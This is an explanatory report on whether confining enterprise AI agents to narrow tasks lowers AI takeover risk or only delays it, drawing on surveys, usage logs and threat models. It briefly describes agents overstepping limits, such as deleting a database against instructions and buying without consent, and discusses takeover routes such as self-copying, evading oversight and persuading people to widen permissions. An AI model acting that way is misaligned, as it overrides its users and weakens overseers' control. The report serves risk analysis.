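# Do narrow enterprise AI agents lower the risk of an AI takeover, or only delay it?

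## What narrow deployment limits, and what a takeover would require

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps toward a goal. It is built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT that companies use in many different products. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next request. Each model call or tool use is one step. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent in this sense, but the same model becomes part of one when its output triggers searches, payments or database changes.

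Most companies that deploy AI agents give each one a bounded job and few steps between human checks, and a 2025 survey of agents in production gives figures for this practice. In this report, narrow deployment means confining an agent to one business task by limiting its tools, permissions, steps or running time. Companies do this mostly for everyday reasons such as reliability and accountability. Some people think it also makes an AI takeover less likely, while others think it only delays one. In a takeover, AI systems would gain lasting control over decisions or resources, and humans would be unable to take that control back.

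### What a company can restrict

A company first sets the agent's task, usually in written instructions. These are a weak limit because they work only as far as the model follows them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which a model didn't. An AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before buying anything.

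Limits on tools and permissions depend much less on the model's compliance. Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions. An affordance is a channel through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. A permission is the authorisation to use that channel in a particular way. An agent may have access to a social media site and permission to read posts there, but not to publish any. Stix and colleagues advise granting only what the task needs, following the principle of least privilege from computer security.

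A cap on steps limits how far an agent can get before a person looks at the work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the oil company ExxonMobil that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its agents typically reason for three or four steps at a time, and the software caps the number of loops. The engineers kept the chains of reasoning short because language models are unreliable over longer ones, so they could allow longer chains if models become more reliable.

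An agent's running time is set separately from its tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs continuously in the background, without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. A company can also wipe an agent's notes after each case or let them accumulate. An agent with stored notes and scheduled runs can continue a piece of work far beyond a single session.

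The last item is contact with other agents. A company can forbid it, allow it only among its own agents, or let its agents exchange requests with other firms' agents. Many business systems already rely on such contact through an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Composition means joining agents so that together they can do what none of them is able or permitted to do alone.

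### Narrow competence and narrow authority

Suppose an online shop uses a general model to handle refunds. The agent can look up an order, write to the customer and issue a refund of up to $100. A staff member approves larger refunds. The same model can also write software and draft contracts, and it does both for the AI company's other customers. The shop has narrowed the agent's authority (what the shop permits and technically enables it to do) but not its competence (what the underlying model is able to do).

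A filter trained only to spot fraudulent refund claims would be narrow in competence. Even if someone gave it the administrator's password, it would only score refund claims, whereas the general model might use the password to do other things.

Zheng and colleagues rate a system's capability and its permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales. Their drilling-data system is at level four for capability because it can take a goal such as "find and fix data gaps" and plan the work. ExxonMobil runs it at level three for autonomy, with a person monitoring outcomes and approving consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A second system, which helps engineers make sense of about 20,000 field reports a year, could operate at level three but only gives advice. The company can change the drilling-data system's autonomy level without reassessing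 its capability.

This flexibility is convenient for the company, and it means that an agent's authority can change much faster than its competence, because the company can raise the refund limit or remove the approval step without training a new model. When companies give models less autonomy than the models can handle, the gap is a deployment overhang, and companies can close it by changing settings.

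### What a takeover would require

The deleted database harmed its owner, but it brought no AI system closer to lasting control of anything. Stix and colleagues class such events as "deviation", where the harm is limited and containment is easy. Takeover-relevant risk covers only those AI failures that raise the chance of a takeover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors in a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe an autonomous system's potential by its capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and also consider weak safeguards. They warn against treating these as necessary conditions, since a single action can matter without prolonged operation. Vermeer, of the research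 organisation RAND, gave a more demanding list in Scientific American in 2025. To cause human extinction, he wrote, an AI would need that objective, control of key physical systems, human helpers, concealment, and the means to carry on without people. A takeover would require less, as it could leave everyone alive.

The takeover requirements that matter most for judging narrow deployment include broad capability, persistence and coordination. Broad capability includes planning over long periods, deceiving people and evading oversight. Persistence means that the system keeps operating when people try to shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to new hardware. Coordination could be among copies of one model or among different agents, but running many copies does not by itself make them coordinate.

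A takeover would require access to consequential systems, and this is where the refunds desk differs most from riskier deployments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts a customer service chatbot with a system connected to cloud infrastructure, which has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Finally, humans must be unable to reverse what has happened. Human approval offers limited protection here, because whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, not on who approved it (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). An engineer can roll back a change to source code, but not a command that has already altered a chemical process. Humans can also lose the ability to reverse decisions gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions handing over one decision after another,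 each for sensible reasons, until people no longer have a practical way to take them back.

The table compares the restrictions with these requirements. The last column lists ways around each limit, some of which don't require any agent to misbehave.

| What the company restricts | Requirement it touches | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Access, through the choice of job | The model's full competence; instructions may fail |
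| Tools and permissions | Access; persistence, if the agent cannot obtain computing power | Influence through people or systems that act on the agent's output |
| Steps | Use of broad capability in long plans | Long plans divided among many short runs |
| Running time | Persistence | Restarts and scheduled runs |
| Memory | Persistence; coordination over time | Records in files, tickets and messages |
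| Contact with other agents | Coordination | Agents that share a model, data or infrastructure |

The limits in the table reduce the opportunity to act on a harmful propensity, whether that propensity comes from flawed training or from a person who directs the system to cause harm. They don't remove the propensity or reduce what the underlying model can do. Reversibility has no row of its own because it depends on several of the limits together. A company protects it by withholding tools whose effects are permanent, keeping logs, and keeping staff who could do the job without the agent.

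### Lowering a risk and delaying it

The words "lower" and "delay" are easy to confuse, because a delayed danger looks like a lower one for as long as the delay lasts. A little arithmetic separates them. The hazard is the chance per year that a takeover occurs, given that none has occurred yet. To get the risk over a whole period, one adds up the yearly hazards and applies

cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−sum of yearly hazards).

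The formula gives slightly less than the plain sum, because a takeover in a later year is possible only if none happened earlier. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company divides its computing power, uses the same formula month by month. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that agents with broad authority come into wide use at the end of year 2, that they pose a 2% risk of takeover each year, and that the danger passes after ten years of exposure. Narrow deployment might postpone their wide use by three years. Separately, better safeguards might halve the annual risk from the end of year 5 onward.

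| Illustrative case | Years of exposure | Sum of hazards | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2 to 12, at 2% | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Three-year delay | 5 to 15, at 2% | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Three-year delay, counted only to year 12 | 5 to 12, at 2% | 0.14 | 13.1% |
| No delay, safeguards from year 5 | 2 to 5 at 2%, then 5 to 12 at 1% | 0.13 | 12.2% |
| Three-year delay, safeguards from year 5 | 5 to 15, at 1% | 0.10 | 9.5% |

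A delay lowers the eventual risk only if something improves in the meantime. On its own, it doesn't change the risk over the full ten years of exposure. If the count stops in year 12, the risk appears to fall from 18.1% to 13.1%, but the delayed path still has three years of exposure left. The fall would be real only if something ended the danger on both paths in year 12. With the safeguards, the delay lowers the risk from 12.2% to 9.5%, because it removes three years of exposure before they arrive.

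Lowering the risk means reducing the hazard itself. If narrow deployment held the hazard at 1% throughout, the risk would be 9.5% with no delay.

The hazard could also rise during a delay. If more capable models raised it to 3% a year from year 5, the risk would be 23.7% without the delay and 25.9% with it. Whether a delay raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than capabilities, and there is little firm evidence about that. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. In that paper's scenario, fitted to the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard in 2.9 months. If the true figure is several years, a short delay reduces the risk very little. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly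 finds that delaying a one-off launch of superintelligent AI brings little benefit when safety progress is very slow.

Gan distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in the world, from step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Limits on a refunds agent affect the state hazard of that deployment but don't directly affect the step hazard of the next training run. Slowing training has different effects. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build before each new capability arrives, but prolongs exposure at each level.

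### The two views

People who think narrow deployment lowers the risk can argue that an autonomous takeover would have to meet several of the listed requirements at once, and that a well-confined agent doesn't meet most of them. The refunds agent cannot rent a server or keep a plan going from one customer to the next, however capable its model is. Such limits also work without anyone knowing whether the model has bad goals or which capabilities are dangerous. Stix and colleagues recommend them for this reason, and expect tighter affordances and permissions to reduce the likelihood, severity and persistence of harm, all else being equal. Frequent checks catch mistakes while they are small. They also show how agents fail, which can help people build better safeguards, so even a delay is useful.

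On this view, the limits need not be temporary. Eric Drexler has proposed that bounded services can jointly do whatever people would want from a general agent. If so, there may be little commercial reason to build agents with open-ended authority, and the hazard would stay low because deploying them never became common.

The opposing view is based on the general model behind the refunds desk. Every upgrade makes that model more competent, and each gain in reliability removes a reason for the approval step. A firm that keeps its agents on short runs pays for staff to check them, while its competitors may not. Stix and colleagues recommend the limits but expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken them. They add that advanced systems might persuade people to grant further permissions. If the limits loosen only once models are much stronger, exposure begins when the hazard is higher than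 it would have been earlier.

Authority can also grow without anyone loosening a limit. Zheng and colleagues rate each component agent in the ExxonMobil system at capability level three and the system that joins them at level four. They conclude that assessors should rate the composed system as a whole. That system belongs to one company, and a human supervises all of it. Agents from many companies, joined by shared protocols, models and infrastructure, might have no such supervisor. Google DeepMind researchers have argued that general capability could arise from such a network even if no single agent in it had that capability, a possibility they call patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence). Each firm could then truthfully report that its own agent was narrow, while the combined network had the general autonomy that each firm had withheld from its agent.

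## A 2025 survey of agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build AI agents how their systems work and how far they can go before a person steps in. The researchers were from UC Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They ran an online survey and interviewed 20 development teams between April and November 2025, and published the results in *Measuring Agents in Production*.

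The survey drew 306 valid responses, mostly from software and machine learning engineers. Many respondents described prototypes or research projects, or didn't give the stage their system had reached, so the main results cover only the 86 who reported a system in production (in live use by its intended users) or in a pilot with a controlled group. All questions were optional, so each result rests on fewer answers, and the number varies. The best-known finding, that 68% of agents run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, comes from 60 answers.

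Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams had an agent in full production, and the other six had one in final pilots. The agents processed insurance claims, answered employees' HR questions, diagnosed faults in online services and explored chemical data, among other jobs.

| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person must act | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
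| People, rather than software, are the main users | 92.5% | 67 survey answers |
| Human checks used to judge the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Workflow laid down in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| Closed frontier model | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| No further training of the model | 14 of 20 | Interviews |

### Steps, workflows and users

The question about steps was how many "steps or cycles" an agent can run before it needs input from its user. The percentages work out to 28 agents at "four or fewer", 13 at "ten or fewer", 10 at tens of steps, 5 at hundreds or more, and 4 with no limit. These figures cover only the steps between human inputs, so an agent that stops for approval every five steps can still take hundreds of steps in a day.

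Pan and colleagues found that agents ran for longer on their own when the count included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams tighten the limits on agents as they move towards deployment. Another possible explanation is that many of the long-running prototypes never became reliable enough to deploy. Either way, the agents that reached users were the more restricted ones.

Most interviewed teams also decided in advance what their agent would do and in what order. Nine used some form of retrieval pipeline, in which the agent looks up documents at set points and works from what it finds. Some of these pipelines had more than 20 parts. Only one team let its agents explore freely. The team kept them in a sandbox, an environment with no access to live systems, and tested their final output before using it.

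Employees were the main users of 52% of the agents, and outside customers were the main users of another 40%. Only five of the 67 agents mainly served other software or other agents. A person who reads each result can notice mistakes. Within individual systems, however, four of the 20 interviewed teams used an orchestrator to direct specialised agents.

### The insurance-approval agent

One interviewed team built an agent for insurance approvals. When a case arrives, the agent looks up what the policy covers, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks in the case. The developers set this order, the goal of each stage, and the kind of result each stage must produce. Within each stage the model has some freedom, such as deciding that a case is risky enough to need a person.

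Nurses use such systems and know the subject well enough to judge the agent's output. A general agent told to "settle this case" might search the patient's other records, write to the clinic or build a program to compare thousands of past claims. The approval agent's workflow includes none of these steps. But the oversight depends partly on the model's own judgement, because a model that wrongly rates a case as safe won't refer it to anyone.

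The agent is narrow in authority rather than competence. Pan and colleagues don't name its model, but 17 of the 20 teams used closed frontier models, which were among the most capable systems then on sale. Ten teams confirmed using Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, and the versions they named included Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Teams generally chose the strongest model they could get because it cost little to run compared with the time of a nurse or a senior engineer. Fourteen teams did no further training. Of the five that fine-tuned a model on their own data, four used it alongside an unmodified general one.

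As with the refunds agent, the company could widen the approval agent's authority without changing the model, here by rewriting the workflow. It could also switch to a more capable model and leave the workflow alone. Some teams keep older models running, though, because their tests and surrounding software depend on the old behaviour.

### Why teams keep their agents narrow

Reliability was the main reason. When survey respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, which includes reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users. Another 17% put compliance first, and 3% put governance first. In the interviews, teams said they limited their agents' steps because the problems were complex, agents that make their own plans are unpredictable, and they needed to hold down time and cost.

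Teams also struggled to measure how reliable their agents were. A programmer can run code and see whether it passes its tests, but an insurer may learn of a wrong decision only through a financial loss or a patient's delayed treatment. One team spent months writing about 40 test scenarios, then six more months expanding the set to roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. A short, fixed workflow lets a person check the final result without trusting every decision that led to it.

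Respondents ranked security below reliability, partly because the restrictions on their agents already dealt with much of the security risk. Six interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes. One agent for diagnosing faults in online services writes a report and proposes a repair, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. Some teams described these measures as security practices, but they also keep an unreliable agent from breaking a live system.

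The protection has gaps. One team tried to give its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting rules. Read-only access can also expose confidential or sensitive information, which 69% of the 29 systems with data on this point retrieved.

Pan and colleagues do not report preventing a takeover as a reason for limiting agents. The limits still block harmful actions, but a company may drop them once mistakes become rare, even if they also protect against a risk it never considered.

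### How reliability sets the number of steps

A simple calculation shows why small errors lead to short runs. Suppose each step goes right with probability *p*, errors are independent of one another, and any error spoils the run. The chance that a run of *n* steps is flawless is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If a company wants that chance to be at least 90%, the longest run it can allow is

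n = ln(0.90) / ln(p).

| Reliability per step | Longest run with a 90% chance of no errors | Chance that ten steps are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 2 steps | 60% |
| 99% | about 10 steps | 90% |
| 99.9% | about 105 steps | 99% |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it run about ten times as long with the same chance of failure. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can work through a hundred steps about as reliably as a 99% agent works through ten, though the difference may look small on a test of single steps.

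The right limit on steps also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each step is 99.9% reliable, a company that needs a 99% chance of a flawless run can allow only about ten steps. Two firms using the same model could therefore reasonably set limits that differ by a factor of ten.

Real agents depart from these assumptions because they can catch some of their own errors. If automated tests caught nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixed them, a model with 99% reliability per step would perform like one with 99.9%. But an early misunderstanding can also spoil every later step, so errors often come in clusters. Pan and colleagues didn't measure reliability per step, and the fact that many agents stop within ten steps doesn't show that their models were 99% reliable.

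### Whether better models will remove the limits

If teams cap steps because models make mistakes, the caps should rise as models improve. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), a study of how models perform in realistic work environments, attributes the short runs and heavy oversight in the survey to models not yet being reliable enough to work alone for long. If that is right, the 68% figure reflects how reliable models were at the time, and the protection these limits offer against a takeover is temporary. Usage records can show better than a survey how fast companies are extending their agents' autonomy.

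Human review can also shrink without anyone abolishing it. Seven of the 20 interviewed teams used a second model to score their agent's output while it was running. The system automatically accepts output that scores above a set threshold, and a person reviews the rest. People also check a sample of the accepted cases, 5% in one example. All these teams could accurately report that humans verify the agent's work, but how much of it humans see depends on the threshold and the sample size, which are both easy to change.

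Pan and colleagues don't say how long the limits will last. They say the teams use human checks because agents are unreliable and test cases with known answers are scarce. They also note that the field has no established way to relax the restrictions without losing the reliability they provide. The plain-language summary of *Measuring Agents in Production* for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML credits developers' success to restrictive system design "rather than smarter artificial intelligence". Several of the interviewed teams were already experimenting with agents that choose their own next steps. Still, a stronger model doesn't by itself supply the missing test cases, so human checks could outlast the step limits.

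Later work points to the same difficulty with verification. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about using AI in software development. Four of the companies had experimental systems that were more capable than any they used regularly. One company had built a group of agents to assess safety risks but kept a human responsible for the final evaluation. Its rules required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, which the company couldn't supply for a system that may respond differently each time. Tests could find particular faults in the companies' software without establishing that it did what people had intended.

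Agents can also reach correct answers without following the required procedure, a problem that higher accuracy doesn't fix. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports an experiment on customer identity checks in which between 31% and 49% of an agent's correct answers came from runs where it had used none of the required verification tools. For one frontier model the share was 48%. A bank that must show a regulator how it checked a customer can't rely on such an answer, even if it is right. The paper proposes confining the model to one step of the procedure at a time, which deliberately gives up autonomy for predictability.

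This evidence suggests that companies will relax step limits sooner than the requirement for a person to approve the result, at least where the law requires a record or where errors take months to show. But approval is a weaker safeguard if reviewers can't keep up. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that human review was already a bottleneck and became harder to sustain as agents produced more. A company in that position can hire reviewers, slow its agents down or check less carefully, and checking less carefully is the only option with no immediate cost.

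### How far the survey can be trusted

Even if the sample had been random, with 60 answers and a result of 68%, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 80%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues found respondents through a Berkeley summit on AI agents, a meetup for people who run agents in production, a university retreat, and posts on LinkedIn, Discord and X. Respondents who had worked on several systems could choose which one to describe, and the instructions suggested the most familiar or the most developed one.

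The sample could be biased in either direction. Companies that send people to a summit on agents are probably more ambitious with them than the average company, so the survey might overstate how autonomous agents are. But the study deliberately concentrates on successful deployments, which leaves out companies that let an agent act freely and then shut it down. If restricted agents are more likely to succeed, the study overstates how restricted agents usually are. The survey also let respondents decide what counts as an agent, so some of the systems with fewer than five steps may be little more than chatbots with a search tool.

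The survey is also old for this field. It closed on 29 October 2025, and AI companies have since replaced the models the interviewed teams named with much stronger ones. If the arithmetic above is roughly right, the step counts are the findings most likely to be out of date. Teams are less likely to have stopped using general models under narrow permissions, because strong models are still cheap compared with expert staff, which was the teams' reason for using them.

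### Evidence from 2026

No later survey has repeated the question about steps, but several give evidence on whether companies still prefer a few closely supervised agents. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The share using agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% a year earlier. Even so, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems, and 68% preferred a single agent to a group.

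In the same survey, the reasons for caution weakened. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and for security it fell from 56% to 44%. Milder worries remained common, and *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 82% had some concern about accuracy. Of the people who used several specialised agents, 85% used agents daily, compared with 54% of those who used one.

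Large companies also say they prefer to focus their use of agents. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that Fortune had ranked highly for their use of agents. Salesforce had cut its internal agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The technology services firm Kyndryl had stopped counting agents and was looking at whole business processes instead. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was introducing agents in about ten areas.

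These executives wanted focus and a return on their investment, and Lazzaro doesn't report safety as a motive. The number of agents a firm uses is also a poor measure of how much authority each one has. In six months, Freeport-McMoRan used agents to process about $500 million in invoices for one product line, and it plans to extend them to others. The total number of agents may be growing even as some firms cut theirs. Salesforce, which both sells and uses agents, announced in August that agent deployments had more than doubled in a year.

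Two VentureBeat surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents, reported in Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026), suggest that some became more cautious during the summer. In July, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or were building towards it. In August the figure was 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42%. The August survey had only 140 respondents, and each survey drew a separate group of volunteers, so part of the change may reflect who answered. In August, 61% of organisations that test agents before release had seen one pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed, which may explain some of the caution. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found even tighter limits, with 90% of retailers and every wholesale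 firm surveyed letting agents look things up but not act.

Agents appear less restrained in surveys of senior leaders. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, December) covers a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. In it, 41% said that agents in their organisation could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. In a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said their AI could act on its own.

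These results can be consistent with those of Pan and colleagues, who asked engineers about one system each. A leader answers for a whole organisation, and will say yes if even one agent among hundreds can approve a large contract. So most agents could be narrow even if many organisations have at least one that isn't. What those exceptions can reach tells us more about takeover risk than the share of agents that are narrow. Four agents in Pan and colleagues' sample had no step limit, but the published figures don't show what tools or permissions they had.

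## Usage records and how quickly limits are relaxed

An AI company's logs record what agents did, rather than what people report about them in surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, and from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The API logs cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could analyse them only one tool call (a single use of a tool) at a time.

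### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

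Duration is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in less time, so the figures could understate how much more users were delegating. The trend also partly reversed after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

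Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners oversee the agent by checking each action in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Watching and stepping in is reasonable for most programming, where a bad edit is easy to find and undo. It is less reassuring for an action with permanent effects, because the user may step in only after the action is done.

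Auto-approval rose quickly. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so the heaviest users reached 750 sessions in five months or less. But those users may have been more trusting from the start, in which case part of the rise reflects who kept using the product rather than a change in habits.

Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval in 11%. Such pauses help with honest mistakes, but a model trying to escape control could choose not to ask.

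### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily. If stronger models had been the only cause, these turns should have jumped in length with each release. Anthropic suggests that users were also gaining trust and setting harder tasks, and that the product was improving. The other reason is that Anthropic's staff intervened less often between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

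Neither observation is conclusive. The published curve is a seven-day average over a fast-growing group of users, who may adopt a new model gradually. Averaging and gradual adoption would both smooth out a jump. The success rate may have doubled because the models improved during those months, in which case staff were responding to new ability rather than discovering ability the models already had.

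Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with its own figures, which measure how long the model runs rather than how long the task would take a person. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences.

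The 50% success rate matters too, because few companies would accept an agent that fails half the time. The earlier calculation for steps also works for time, if the chance of an error is the same for every minute's worth of human work. The longest task the model can complete with probability *p* is then

t = 5 hours × ln(p) / ln(0.50).

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human working time |
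|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 90% | about 46 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The size of the overhang therefore depends on the reliability a company needs. A programmer who can rerun a failed job may be giving the model far less autonomy than it can handle, while an insurer using the same model may have no overhang.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to say that customers should delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. The overhang may still be real, but nobody has independently measured its size.

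Exposure to AI takeover risk could grow without any new model, partly because it grows with use. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### What single tool calls can show

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its API and had Claude classify each one. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

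These figures support the view that most agents are well confined, with some qualifications. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound on what the logs show. On the other hand, a customer may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Humans were also involved in a smaller share of calls on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

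Claude also scored each call for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine system monitoring scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 and 2.2, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Few groups scored high on both scales, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests. To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups with too few customers or calls, which could easily include an unusual deployment with dangerous access.

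The most important limitation is that Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it can't reconstruct how a customer's agents work together. For example, a company might have one agent that reads suppliers' contracts, a second that updates the list of approved suppliers and a third that pays invoices. The logs would contain a document search, a database edit and a payment, each of which looks routine. They wouldn't show that the three agents together choose which suppliers the company pays. If the second agent ran on another company's model, its calls wouldn't be in Anthropic's logs.

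For the same reason, the share of calls that are irreversible isn't the share of jobs that include one. If such calls were scattered at random, a job with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice they probably cluster in certain agents, so most jobs would include none and some would include many. The study doesn't show which pattern holds. It is good evidence that individual actions are mostly low-risk, but almost no evidence about how actions combine, which is what the opposing view is about.

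Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort.

### What enterprise platforms allow

Many companies configure their agents on a ready-made platform, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025, including 13 enterprise platforms. They graded each product's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user, on a scale devised by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. (Zheng and colleagues used a different five-level scale for ExxonMobil's drilling-data system.)

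| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and carry out the work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs approval at certain points |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and the user can watch |

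On the enterprise platforms, agents were at autonomy levels 1–2 while being designed and often at levels 3–5 once deployed. The designer chooses the agent's triggers, permitted actions and safeguards. After that, a new email or a database change can start it. On six of the platforms, deployed agents could finish a task with no human involved during the run. HubSpot's platform required approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers could run without it.

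An agent can therefore be narrow in its task and still operate at level 5. The designer approves a general rule, and nobody reviews individual cases unless the rule requires it. This is efficient when the cases resemble those the designer had in mind, but otherwise the agent may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices.

Stopping an agent can be difficult too. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to pause or stop agents on three of the enterprise platforms (HubSpot's, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n). On some platforms the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 products had frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those, none of them enterprise platforms, came with published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

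These levels don't necessarily contradict the finding that most production agents stop for a person within ten steps, because the two studies measured different things. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information, without testing the products, and recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. Their levels therefore show how much autonomy the platforms allow, and customers may choose much less. They also included only products that reached at least level 2, so the sample leans towards more autonomous agents.

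The Index also excludes tools that companies keep for internal use and vertical agents, which are built for a single industry or profession, such as agents for legal analysis. The insurance-approval agent wouldn't have qualified. The Index therefore provides little information about vertical agents, which account for much of narrow deployment. It does show that on several widely used platforms, taking the human out of a running task only requires a configuration change.

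Even the limits that companies do set don't always hold. In a survey by the research firm EMA, about two-thirds of enterprises had seen an agent go beyond its intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

### Evidence of loosening and tightening

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The 2025 edition surveyed 1,993 companies, according to Staufer and colleagues, which makes it much larger than most surveys on agents.

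The question was about how widely organisations use agents, though, not what the agents are allowed to do. A company that gives every department an agent for looking up documents is scaling agents, but it may not have relaxed any limits. Adding agents still creates more opportunities for failure and more possible connections between them.

VentureBeat's surveys are more relevant because they cover human review. The figures described earlier, which fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, combine current practice with plans for the next year, and plans are easier to abandon. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes to live systems go ahead with only automated tests, and 24% were preparing to.

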